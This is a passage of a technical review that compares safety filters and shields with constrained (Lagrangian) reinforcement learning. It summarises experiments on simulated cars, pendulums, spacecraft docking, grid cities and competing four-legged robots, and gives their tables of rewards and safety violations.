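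Each agent trained five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The agent with the look-ahead filter committed no violations in any run. The agent with the value filter committed some, but fewer than either unfiltered agent. Constrained Policy Optimization had the most violations on Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most on Circle.

Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On Circle, the agent with the look-ahead filter learned fastest and ended with a clearly higher return than the others. The filter can't have raised the best achievable return, because an unfiltered car could drive the same way. Unfiltered SAC must therefore have settled on a worse policy than it could have found. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter blocked fast driving that would have hit the wall, so more of the training data came from useful laps.

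Constrained Policy Optimization earned much less reward in the same number of steps, but this is weak evidence about the effect of constraints. It is on-policy, while SAC is off-policy and can reuse old data. Its network also had only 64 units per hidden layer, compared with 256 for the other agents. When Oh and colleagues trained it until its return levelled off, it matched the other agents on Goal. On Circle it matched unfiltered SAC and the value filter, but not the look-ahead filter.

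The comparison with unfiltered SAC is more informative, because the filtered and unfiltered agents used the same learning algorithm and network. But the filter relied on a fallback policy that had already trained for 2 million steps in the simulator, 20 times as long as the agents trained on Goal, and the violation counts cover only the agents' own training. For the value filter, Oh and colleagues also tried several safety thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations.

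This may be worthwhile for an engineer with a good simulator, since one filter can serve every task with the same dynamics and failures. If training must happen on a real machine, those 2 million steps must also be run there or in a simulator that doesn't match the machine exactly.

### A filter that learns its model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) start with less information. Their shield learns the dynamics during training with Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The shield still needs a backup controller and an invariant set in which that controller keeps the system safe.

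Like other backup filters, the shield checks each proposed action by predicting what would happen if the backup controller took over afterwards. It predicts regions that probably contain the future states, and all these regions must be safe. If each check allows a risk of 0.0001, an episode of 1,000 steps stays safe with probability at least 1 − 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.9, provided the uncertainty estimates are right.

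Goodall and Belardinelli did five training runs in each of ten environments. They compared their shield with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), PPO-Lagrangian and two shields that use an exact model. The table shows average returns at the end of training, with the percentage of episodes that stayed safe in brackets. That percentage was 100 for every shield.

| Environment | Gaussian-process shield | Better exact-model shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
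|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 200 | 200 | 200 (100) | 188 (91) |
| Balancing while moving | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152 (98) | 171 (81) |
| Mountain Car | 91.3 | 85.1 | −30.4 (99.5) | 73.2 (88) |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 | 32.7 | 32.5 (100) | 32.9 (100) |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 (94) | 34.2 (0) |
| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (90) | 33.4 (15) |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92) | 33.4 (0) |
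| Road | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 (97) | 22.9 (0) |
| Road in two dimensions | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 (97) | 24.1 (7) |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98) | 624 (0) |

Among the methods that were completely safe, the Gaussian-process shield had the highest return in seven environments. Two of these were ties, and in Obstacle 3 its lead of 0.4 was far smaller than the standard error of about 6. The perfect safety record applies only to the end of training, and violations occurred early on, before the model's uncertainty estimates had become accurate.

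The shield can greatly reduce reward. When the task was to move while balancing the pole, CPO earned about five times as much reward as the shielded agent and stayed safe in 98 per cent of episodes. Whether the extra reward justifies the unsafe episodes depends on how much harm a fall does.

In Hopper, a simulated robot earns points for staying upright and for hopping forward. The shield overrode the agent at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. It kept the robot upright for 1,000 steps, earning 1 point per step and nothing for forward movement. The result shows that the backup controller is good at balancing, but not that an agent can learn to hop safely with this shield.

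Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the comparison is unfair in both directions. The two constrained methods were at a disadvantage because they had no backup controller or invariant set. The exact-model shields had an advantage because they knew the dynamics and ran without the noise and disturbances that the Gaussian-process shield had to handle. On the basic pole-balancing task, the shielded agent also learned more than ten times faster than the constrained agents, but the shield may not be the reason, because the agent practised inside its learned model while the constrained agents learned only from steps in the environment.

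### Violations that the budget allows

PPO-Lagrangian had no safe episodes in four of the ten environments. That would be disastrous if a single violation destroyed the machine, but it doesn't prove that the training failed, because the agent's budget may have allowed those violations. A fairer test would measure whether the agent stayed within its budget, or would set the budget to zero.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes an agent that controls a machine and chooses how long to wait before the next control update, since longer waits save communication. In one version, a safety check overrides any action that it predicts will cause a violation. A Lagrangian version only penalises such actions, with a budget of 0.01, which it appears to have exceeded. Its final policies had violation rates of about 43 per cent on a pendulum and 59 per cent on a quadrotor. On the pendulum the standard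 deviation was 49 percentage points, which suggests that some runs hardly ever had violations and others had them nearly all the time.

The best policies saved during Lagrangian training had violation rates of 8 and 35 per cent. They also updated the controls more often than the agent with the override, so they did worse on both safety and communication. The agent with the override had no violations, but this follows from how the override works and isn't an independent experimental finding.

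#### A Lagrangian agent with a budget of zero

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, included a zero budget in their tests. Their agents cross a simulated grid city to reach a goal. During school hours, pedestrians block the shortest route, and walking into them ends the episode. The Large Map also has a military zone that is always forbidden. On the smaller Stochastic Map, the agent has a 30 per cent chance at each step of repeating its previous move whatever it chooses, so it can run into the pedestrians if it turns too late.

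The agent chooses among four manoeuvres, called options, that each take it to the next junction in one direction, rather than choosing single steps. A critic learns the probability that a whole manoeuvre will be safe, and the shield multiplies the policy's probabilities by these values and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the policy goes up with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the critic estimates that these manoeuvres are safe with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the shielded agent goes up with probability 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14. The shield works like a soft version of action masking because it makes a dangerous choice less likely without ruling it out.

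Each agent trained ten times for 500,000 steps. The table shows how much the shield reduced total violations, both with a critic trained beforehand and with one that learned alongside the policy.

| Map | Compared with | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Same manoeuvres, no safety method | almost no violations left | 87% fewer |
| Large | Same manoeuvres, Lagrangian | almost no violations left | 83% fewer |
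| Stochastic | Same manoeuvres, Lagrangian | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Stochastic | Same manoeuvres, fixed penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Stochastic | Single steps, one-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

The figures for the critic that learned alongside the policy are easier to interpret, because a critic trained beforehand needs its own data, and Ascari and colleagues don't state whether the totals include violations that occurred while it was being collected.

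They made a serious effort to tune the Lagrangian agent, trying four cost limits and four step sizes for the multiplier. Since a violation ends the episode and has a cost of 1, the limit is roughly the share of episodes that may end in a violation. The next table shows the average return and total violations for each setting on the Large Map, over three runs. A return of about 0.6 means the agent learned to reach the goal reliably, and 0 means it never did.

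| Cost limit | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.02 | Step size 0.05 | Step size 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61; 817 | 0.41; 638 | 0.20; 370 | 0; 206 |
| 0.05 | 0.61; 828 | 0.60; 773 | 0.09; 339 | 0; 211 |
| 0.15 | 0.61; 864 | 0.41; 593 | 0.10; 329 | 0; 270 |
| 0.3 | 0.61; 835 | 0.61; 832 | 0.40; 481 | 0.16; 350 |

With a larger step size, the agent had fewer violations but usually stopped reaching the goal. Ascari and colleagues chose a limit of 0.05 and a step size of 0.02, the setting with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. If the main experiment had a similar total number of violations, an 83 per cent reduction would leave about 130, so the shield with a critic trained alongside the policy was still far from guaranteeing safety.

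Even agents with a budget of zero broke the rule between 206 and 817 times, so a generous budget doesn't explain the gap. On the Stochastic Map, all 16 settings produced between 77 and 95 violations, with no clear trend as the limit changed. Most of the violations probably happened while the agents were still learning what was dangerous.

The shield had a large advantage here because Ascari and colleagues gave it correct safety rules and perfect sensors for the four neighbouring cells. The agent itself observed only its position and whether it was school time, so the Lagrangian agent had to run into pedestrians to learn where they were.

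### How strong the constrained baselines are

A filter can also look good because it is compared with weak constrained agents. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe learning methods, found Lagrangian methods generally safer than methods based on CPO, which kept rewards high at the expense of safety. The Gaussian-process study instead found CPO at least as safe as PPO-Lagrangian in all ten environments. A filter's advantage over either method may therefore depend heavily on the tasks and settings.

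Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examined this dependence in eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. They first trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to find the reward achievable at each level of cost. Then they compared the best fixed multiplier with the ordinary update and a PID update, at two cost limits per task. They ran each setting ten times, for a total of 2,480 training runs.

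A constraint can greatly reduce reward at one limit and barely reduce it at another. When a point-shaped robot had to drive in a circle, lowering the limit below about 20 greatly reduced its reward, while raising it above that added little. For Hopper, the reward rose steeply with the limit up to about 25, then slowly up to about 300, and then steeply again. A filter study that tests its constrained baseline at a single limit can therefore make the constraint's effect on reward look small or large, depending on the limit chosen.

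No update rule was best in every case. The table shows average returns and costs for four robots that had to run as fast as possible under a speed limit, with a cost limit of 25. The ± values are standard deviations.

| Robot | Ordinary update: return | Ordinary update: cost | PID update: return | PID update: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,683 | 24.5 ± 6.2 | 1,444 | 26.6 ± 15.7 |
| Walker | 3,128 | 22.6 ± 5.6 | 3,132 | 29.8 ± 12.7 |
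| Half-cheetah | 2,746 | 22.3 ± 15.1 | 2,965 | 16.8 ± 28.3 |
| Ant | 3,387 | 27.8 ± 5.0 | 3,332 | 18.6 ± 7.6 |

The ordinary update met the limit on average for three robots and the PID update for two. But Hopper's average cost of 24.5 is just under the limit of 25, so if the costs are spread evenly around that average, nearly half of them exceed the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need.

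Choosing a fixed multiplier in advance didn't solve the problem. In the circle task, it produced an average cost of only 4.75 against a limit of 25, so the robot was much more cautious than necessary. The test of PID control suggests that the improvements Stooke and colleagues found with PID may not carry over to every task without tuning. The test used only one group of settings and no derivative term, so it doesn't refute those improvements.

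Newer constrained methods might compare better with filters. Zhang and colleagues report that their disturbance-rejecting multiplier reduced violations by up to 74 per cent compared with existing Lagrangian methods. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) kept average cost within budget in all six test settings. In several, their agent had both a higher average reward and a lower average cost than the human baseline.

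*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) presents another Lagrangian method, which met its safety limits in every task tested. The paper also argues that confining a policy to an estimated safe set often makes it too cautious, which fits the Gaussian-process shield's low return when the pole had to move. None of the three studies of shield or look-ahead filters included these newer methods.

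### Comparisons with equal information

The difference in violations during training holds despite these objections. Adding a valid filter to SAC eliminated violations without changing the learning algorithm or network, while Lagrangian agents with a zero budget still broke the rule hundreds of times on the Large Map. These results show that it helps to have safety information and use it before each action. The constrained agents never had that information, so the results don't show that correcting actions works better than searching only among safe ones.

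The evidence that filters lead to higher rewards is much weaker. The car study favoured filters in ways that had nothing to do with safety, and the Gaussian-process shield lost most of the available reward in one environment. The results do show that a filter need not reduce reward, at least when it is permissive and the agent trains with it.

The one-step shield in the city experiment gives a fairer comparison, because it used the same rules and sensors as the shield for whole manoeuvres. On the Stochastic Map, the manoeuvre shield had 75 per cent fewer violations than the one-step shield, even when its critic learned alongside the policy. Checking only the next cell can miss the danger of sliding into a pedestrian two moves later.

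On the Large Map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations, but this means little because it never learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent that used whole manoeuvres solved the map, so it was the manoeuvres that made the long route learnable, while the shield made learning safer.

An older benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues comes closest to comparing, on equal terms, the correction of unsafe actions with a search among safe ones. They gave action replacement, action projection and action masking the same kind of safety check, based on an invariant set computed in advance. They tested five learning algorithms on balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moved in two dimensions.

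All three approaches kept the system safe, so they were compared on reward. Replacement earned the highest average reward across the algorithms, although it is comparatively simple to build. Subtracting a penalty whenever the safety check intervened improved performance further. Given equal information, masking unsafe actions in advance was no safer than correcting them and earned less on average than replacing them.

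The choice of tasks may have helped replacement. In both tasks, the agent earns reward by keeping the system near a stable position, and a typical backup controller pushes the system toward that position, so an intervention can improve both reward and safety. In a task such as driving fast around a circle near a wall, a backup controller that slows the car would lower the reward, and the ranking could be different.

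## Experiments that remove the filter or change the conditions

The comparisons so far tested agents with the filter on, so their safety results measure the combined effect of the policy and the filter. Researchers have to switch the filter off to find out what the policy does alone. They can also leave the system as it is and change the environment.

These tests can reveal three faults. Suppose a car has trained on dry roads behind a filter without hitting anything. If it hits the wall once engineers switch the filter off, the policy depends on the filter. If it hits the wall on a wet road with the filter on, the filter's model of the brakes is out of date. A car that trained without a filter but with a limit on safety violations may crash on the wet road because it met the limit only in the conditions it trained in. Engineers can deal with dependence by keeping the filter, but this doesn't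 help if the filter's model is wrong.

### An ablation with 880 agents

An ablation removes parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches and is about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

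The four filters combine two ways of checking an action with two ways of correcting it. They check it against an invariant safe set worked out in advance or by simulating a backup controller, and they correct it by replacement or projection. There were five training arrangements:

- no filter
- no filter, with a penalty for breaking the rule
- a filter
- a filter, with a penalty for each intervention
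- a filter, with the executed action recorded instead of the proposed one.

Hamilton and colleagues trained ten agents, each with a different random seed, for every combination they tested. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and tested the finished policies 100 times with the filter on and off. The table shows the results for PPO on two-dimensional docking. The last column is the average number of steps over the speed limit divided by the average length of a run.

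| Filter used in training | Penalty for interventions | Docked, filter on (%) | Docked, filter off (%) | Steps over the limit, filter off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, precomputed set | no | 85 | 83 | 67 |
| Replacement, precomputed set | yes | 88 | 89 | 0.2 |
| Replacement, simulated backup | no | 92 | 34 | 84 |
| Replacement, simulated backup | yes | 73 | 46 | 36 |
| Projection, precomputed set | no | 96 | 23 | 92 |
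| Projection, precomputed set | yes | 93 | 80 | 39 |
| Projection, simulated backup | no | 96 | 19 | 93 |
| Projection, simulated backup | yes | 95 | 77 | 43 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, and that the random seed partly determines which ones do. They judge dependence by how much return and success fall when the filter is off. Success alone can hide dependence. The agents in the top row, for example, docked almost as often without the filter but were speeding two-thirds of the time. Even with the filter on, their average return was −22.5, so low that only repeated speed penalties could explain it, so that filter seems to have let the spacecraft slightly exceed the speed limit.

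The penalty reduced speeding for every filter in the table but nearly eliminated it for only one, possibly because the penalty was so small. Each intervention subtracted 0.001 from the agent's reward, while docking added 1, so an agent that triggered the filter 200 times lost only 0.2. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work. In three dimensions, with the same penalty, agents exceeded the speed limit on fewer than 1 per cent of steps for three of the four filters.

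The fourth filter, projection with a simulated backup, failed in three dimensions for a different reason. It intervened at essentially every step, and hardly any spacecraft docked. Policies trained with a speeding penalty and no filter docked in 80 per cent of tests on their own, but in only 3 per cent with this filter added.

Recording the executed action was the worst arrangement for PPO. None of these agents docked without the filter, and on the pendulum task they lost control after an average of 65 of the 200 steps. SAC agents balanced the pendulum well with the same arrangement, which fits the earlier point that off-policy algorithms can learn from actions the policy didn't choose. We can learn little from SAC's docking results, because the reward had been designed for PPO and SAC agents docked in fewer than 6 per cent of the two-dimensional tests under every arrangement.

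#### Training with a penalty and no filter

Agents trained with no filter and a penalty for speeding performed consistently well when tested without a filter. With PPO, they exceeded the limit on about one step per run. Hamilton and colleagues call this training setup the most effective overall, but recommend a filter with an intervention penalty if the agent must also be safe while it learns. They rank the setups by how the trained policy performs without a filter, so the ranking excludes the violations during training that a filter is meant to prevent.

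The same agents indicate roughly how much chance affects the results. Hamilton and colleagues trained a separate group for comparison with each filter, but didn't use the filter in training, so the four groups should have performed about equally. In two-dimensional docking without a filter, their success rates were 68, 69, 76 and 93 per cent. A difference of 20 percentage points between two filters in the table may therefore be due to chance. The differences in speeding are much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

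#### Unfair comparisons in earlier studies

Hamilton and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier studies from their original code and found comparisons whose setup favoured the safe-learning method. In some, the safe-learning agents started from an easier range of conditions. In others, the ordinary agents had to continue after a crash, so they had to learn to recover from an accident that would have ended a real run. Some researchers tuned their own method but left the ordinary algorithm at its default settings. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They also object to reporting a single training run, because the random seed alone can decide whether an agent succeeds.

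### Switching a shield off gradually

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent can learn from a shield and then do without it. The six grid tasks include crossing a maze of traps without knowing the exact starting position. The shield tracks every state the agent could be in, given its actions and observations so far, and masks any action that could lead out of the winning region. Building the shield requires knowing which moves are possible, but not how likely they are.

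The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm. In two of the arrangements, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. Carr and colleagues then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually to zero. The table shows the average number of violations across the six tasks, with at most one per episode.

| Arrangement | During learning | After learning |
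|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

After the mask was suddenly switched off, the agents broke the rule in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. This was likely, because an agent that trains behind a mask learns only from permitted actions and never finds out that the others are dangerous.

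During a gradual switch-off, the agent occasionally takes a forbidden action and receives a negative reward for it. The 27 violations during learning make this method look better than it is, because the shield was still blocking many unsafe actions. The 5 violations afterwards are better evidence that the agents had learned to avoid unsafe actions. But gradual switch-off is unsuitable where a single violation would be a catastrophe. Carr and colleagues suggest it for shields that are too cautious, or that guard against states that are unfortunate but not critical to safety.

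Some unshielded agents also received the list of possible states. They often learned faster than agents without it, but still took unsafe actions. The list shows where the agent might be, whereas the shield also computes where each action could lead. The shield's advantage therefore doesn't come only from better information about the current state.

### Training a policy to be safe alone

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes a filter designed to be removed after training. The filter intervenes if the estimated risk of failure after the proposed action exceeds the risk after the backup policy's action by more than a threshold. For example, if the risks are 3 per cent and 1 per cent, a filter with a threshold of 1.5 percentage points intervenes because the difference is 2 points.

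The backup policy then takes over, but the learning algorithm receives a record in which the episode ends with a penalty of 1. The agent therefore can't earn reward after a rescue, which an ordinary filter would allow.

Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the policy when it runs without the filter:

- its probability of failure is at most the backup policy's probability of failure plus ε
- its reward falls short of the best safe policy's by at most P(1 + 1/(1 − γ)) + ε.

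Here ε is the policy's shortfall from the best return in the modified training problem, and P is the probability that the best safe policy would trigger the filter. Both failure probabilities are discounted, so later failures count less.

With γ = 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward can reach 100. If P is 0.01, the filter reduces this total by at most about 1. The safety bound is much harder to use, because a policy whose return is 1 below the best possible has an ε of 1, and at that value the bound doesn't rule out failure every time. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 would divide the ε in the safety bound by 100 but also roughly double the possible loss of reward from the filter.

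The filter must also leave at least one permitted action in every state. Otherwise an agent can reach a state where intervention is unavoidable, and the best strategy may be to collect a lot of reward on the way there and accept the penalty. This probably happened in a test with half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A filter that predicted the height only one step ahead prevented all violations in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe when the filter was removed. Policies trained with filters that predicted several steps ahead were consistently safe without the filters. They earned about as much reward as Constrained Policy Optimization and had far fewer violations in training.

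Another way to remove dependence on the filter is to train the policy to imitate the filter's corrections. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tests this with three agents that must reach their goals without hitting each other or four obstacles. Without the imitation step, policies trained with SAC collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes once the filter was removed. The paper attributes this to action aliasing, described earlier, in which different unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action. Policies trained without the imitation step using IQL, an algorithm that stays close to the actions in its data, collided in 8 per cent of episodes. With the imitation step, neither the SAC nor the IQL policies collided.

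Other recent methods keep the filter. *FAITH* (2026) adds no safety term to the task reward and evaluates the policy and the filter as one system. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to work with it. The policy then depends on the filter by design, and the system is only as safe as its filter.

### Removing the filter before training

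Removing the filter before training tests whether it helps an agent learn, not whether a trained agent depends on it. *Learning When to Act*, the study of agents that choose how long to wait between control updates, compares agents trained with a filter and an intervention penalty with new agents trained without either.

The new agents had to update the controls more often. The average wait between updates fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. A measure of how far the machine strayed from its target position doubled for the cart and tripled for the quadrotor. The filter and penalty therefore helped the agents learn to wait longer while staying closer to the target. Since the test removed both together, it can't show how much each contributed.

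A larger quadrotor simulation with 12 state variables comes closer to testing whether the policy depends on the filter. The filter never intervened during tests of the finished policy, so switching it off would not have changed those runs. Its benefit in this case came entirely from training. An agent trained without the filter waited about as long between updates but tilted about twice as much.

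### Changing the conditions

A policy can satisfy a safety rule throughout training and still break it when the task lasts longer. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, trained a policy to move a cart to the right while keeping the pole on it within 0.15 radians of upright. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the policy was perfectly safe without a shield. In runs of 1,000 steps, its probability of being safe was essentially zero, while the shielded policy was still safe every time.

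A slow drift would be enough to cause this. If the pole leaned by another 0.0005 radians at each step, it would be at 0.1 radians after 200 steps, so no training run would contain a violation, but it would pass the limit just after step 300. This policy was trained for reward alone, but a constrained policy could fail in the same way, because a cost budget measured over 200 steps doesn't penalise violations after that.

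Bastani's shield didn't depend on the length of the run. At each step, it checked whether a backup policy could bring the cart and pole into an invariant safe set within 100 steps. The test also left the dynamics unchanged and gave the shield an accurate model of them. The test therefore shows that a shield can protect a policy outside its training conditions, as long as the shield's own assumptions still hold. But the shield also reduced the distance the learned policy travelled, even in the 200-step runs.

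A change in the number of agents caused a similar failure in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. Policies that had learned to imitate the filter had no collisions in tests with three agents, but collided in 2 to 13 per cent of episodes with 16. Without the imitation step, policies trained with either algorithm collided in every episode, because the training data contained no crowded near-collisions. Giving more weight to reward in training raised the share of agents that reached their goals from 93.2 to as much as 97.9 per cent. It also made collisions among 16 agents more common, although tests in the original three-agent setting remained free of collisions.

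#### When the filter's model is wrong

*Learning When to Act* tests outdated filters by changing each machine's mass by up to 30 per cent without adjusting the filter's settings. Every run finished safely. When the cart-pole system was 30 per cent lighter, the filter intervened on 13.9 per cent of steps, compared with almost none normally, and the average wait between updates fell by 37 per cent. Training with masses that varied by up to 40 per cent removed this sensitivity with only minor drawbacks.

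This is encouraging, but the tasks were forgiving because the backup controller keeps measuring the machine's position and steering it back towards a stable point, so it can correct moderate errors in the model. A car approaching a wall can't recover this way. If its brakes are worn, a filter that still assumes the old stopping distance will intervene too late.

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) update the dynamics model while the system is running. They point out that constrained methods and shields often assume fixed dynamics, and argue that training alone can't ensure safety when the dynamics change. Their method predicts the next state with a weighted sum of functions learned in advance. The method recalculates these weights from recent observations, so the prediction can adjust to a different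 friction or mass without retraining the policy.

The shield also adds a safety margin based on its recent prediction errors. Suppose it has recorded 99 errors and is set to allow a 5 per cent chance that the next one will exceed the margin. The margin is then the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.3 metres, the agent may take an action only if the shield predicts that the agent will stay more than 0.3 metres from any obstacle.

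This calculation assumes that the next error will resemble the earlier ones. If the floor becomes slippery, the recorded errors all come from the old floor and the margin may be too small. An adaptive version changes the margin as new errors arrive, but it can only react after the first bad predictions. In simulated robot tasks that included dynamics not seen in training, Kwon and colleagues found that this approach balanced reward and safety better than the alternatives they tested. Their theoretical result relates the average rate of violations to the prediction error, so it doesn't rule out individual failures.

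#### When the rule changes

These experiments changed the environment but kept the same safety rule. In the two-machine example, the rule itself would change if engineers lowered the circuit's limit from 2 to 1.9 kilowatts. The action (0.2, 1.8) would then overload the circuit, whichever method produced it. The engineers would have to retrain a constrained policy or add a filter to it.

A policy trained behind a projection filter might still propose (1.2, 2.8). If the engineers give the filter the new limit, it changes the proposal to (0.15, 1.75), which is safe and scores about −3.99. The best possible score is now −3.97, so the policy loses only about 0.02. The loss could be much greater with a larger change in the limit or a different kind of filter.

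## Tests of how easily policies and safeguards are exploited

An opponent can look for behaviour that makes a policy lose or break its safety rule. The training algorithm can unintentionally push a policy towards actions that are more dangerous than a learned safety estimate indicates. An optimiser can find solutions that satisfy a written rule but defeat its purpose. Researchers have measured how policies perform against opponents and how far safety estimates err, but the claim that optimisers exploit written rules rests mainly on argument.

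### A game between two robots

*Turning Safety into Competence* measures exploitability in a touchdown game between two four-legged robots. They start at opposite ends of a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide, and the first to reach the line at the far end wins. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. When the robots collide, the one that was moving faster towards the other is at fault.

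One robot's gain is the other's loss, so the game has a value, which is the average result a player can guarantee by playing perfectly, whoever the opponent is. If the robots and their roles are identical, the value is zero. A policy's exploitability is the gap between this value and the policy's result against the opponent that does best against it. Suppose a policy beats most opponents but always feints left before it runs right. An opponent that has learned this habit might win 70 per cent of games and lose 30, a net win rate of 0.4. The policy's exploitability is then at least 0.4, however well it does against other opponents.

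Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching to another policy, and both then have an exploitability of zero. The study proves that if two policies are in equilibrium in a game where perfect filters correct both players, then the policies and filters together are in equilibrium in the original game, provided both players use only safe policies. If a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy, a perfect filter would leave that policy's actions unchanged, so the player could make the same gain in the filtered game, which contradicts the equilibrium there. The result extends the single-agent theorem of Oh and colleagues to two opposing players.

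The theorem doesn't cover an opponent that is willing to crash. Such an attacker could run straight at a defender whose filter makes it step aside. If the attacker caused a collision in four games out of ten and scored in the other six, its net win rate would be 0.2, even if no safe opponent could win more games than it lost. The theorem also assumes perfect filters, and how exploitable the policies become with imperfect ones is an open question.

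#### Training and simulated results

The study's method, S2C (Safety to Competence), trains the filter first, without rewarding it for winning. A fallback policy learns to keep the robot safe while an adversary learns to make it fail, and a critic learns to judge how safe each action is. If the critic rejects a proposed action, the filter searches for the nearest one that the critic accepts, or uses the fallback policy if the search fails. The competing policies then train with this filter in place. Each policy has a 35 per cent chance of facing an earlier opponent instead of the current one, so it can't succeed by specialising against a single style of play.

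The test compared S2C with eight baselines. Four were trained without a filter. Of these, one ended the episode after a violation, one subtracted a fixed penalty, one used Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), and one used PPO-Lagrangian. The other four were the same policies with S2C's filter added after training. All nine methods used the same network and training schedule, with five training runs each.

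The table shows the percentage of games each method won and the percentage in which it committed no violation. In the second version of the game, one robot attacks a line and the other defends it until time runs out. Each method played 31,200 games in each version.

| Method | Touchdown race: won | Touchdown race: safe | Attack and defence: won | Attack and defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
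| Early termination | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 | 75.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 |
| CPO | 37.6 | 65.3 | 22.3 | 46.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| Early termination, filter added | 51.3 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty, filter added | 53.5 | 89.2 | 41.6 | 76.6 |
| CPO, filter added | 40.5 | 84.3 | 30.6 | 71.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, filter added | 44.6 | 91.5 | 49.5 | 75.7 |

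In the touchdown race, the strongest opponent had a net win rate of 0.11 against S2C, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 against the baselines. If no games were drawn, the opponent won about 55 games in a hundred at a net win rate of 0.11 and 77 at 0.54. S2C also had the highest Elo rating, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess, at 139. The next best was 37, a difference that corresponds to S2C winning about 64 per cent of games between the two.

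The figure of 0.11 is a lower limit on S2C's true exploitability, because the opponents came from a fixed pool of policies trained with the nine methods. An opponent trained specifically to beat the finished S2C policy might do better. The baselines also played against S2C, the strongest player in the pool, so their high figures may partly reflect its general strength. But the pool included unfiltered policies that often broke the rules, so S2C did well against some opponents that the theorem doesn't cover. Even with its own filter, S2C committed a violation in one game out of ten.

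#### Adding the filter after training

In the touchdown race, adding the filter after training made every baseline safer, by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. PPO-Lagrangian with the added filter was about as safe as S2C but won far fewer games. In the attack and defence game, the added filter cut the early-termination policy's win rate from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent without making it safer.

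*Turning Safety into Competence* attributes the poor results to the problem described earlier, in which a policy trained without a filter keeps triggering one that is added later. A correction that makes the robot brake or turn away probably also gives its opponent an opening. *FAITH* reports that in a simulated task with no opponent, driving a car around a circle, the average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when the policy trained without the filter it would later use.

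Training behind the filter worked better than either adding a constraint to the training objective or making a repair after training. The comparison with the unfiltered baselines is uneven because S2C's filter was itself trained against an adversary. The filtered baselines used the same filter in the games, so comparing against them gives better evidence that training with the filter reduces exploitability.

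#### Games against a person

The study also tested a physical robot against a human opponent in the attack and defence game. Each method played ten games in each role. The table shows the number of touchdowns, games in which the robot defended its line until time ran out, and games in which it committed no violation.

| Method | Touchdowns | Safe games, attacking | Successful defences | Safe games, defending |
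|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

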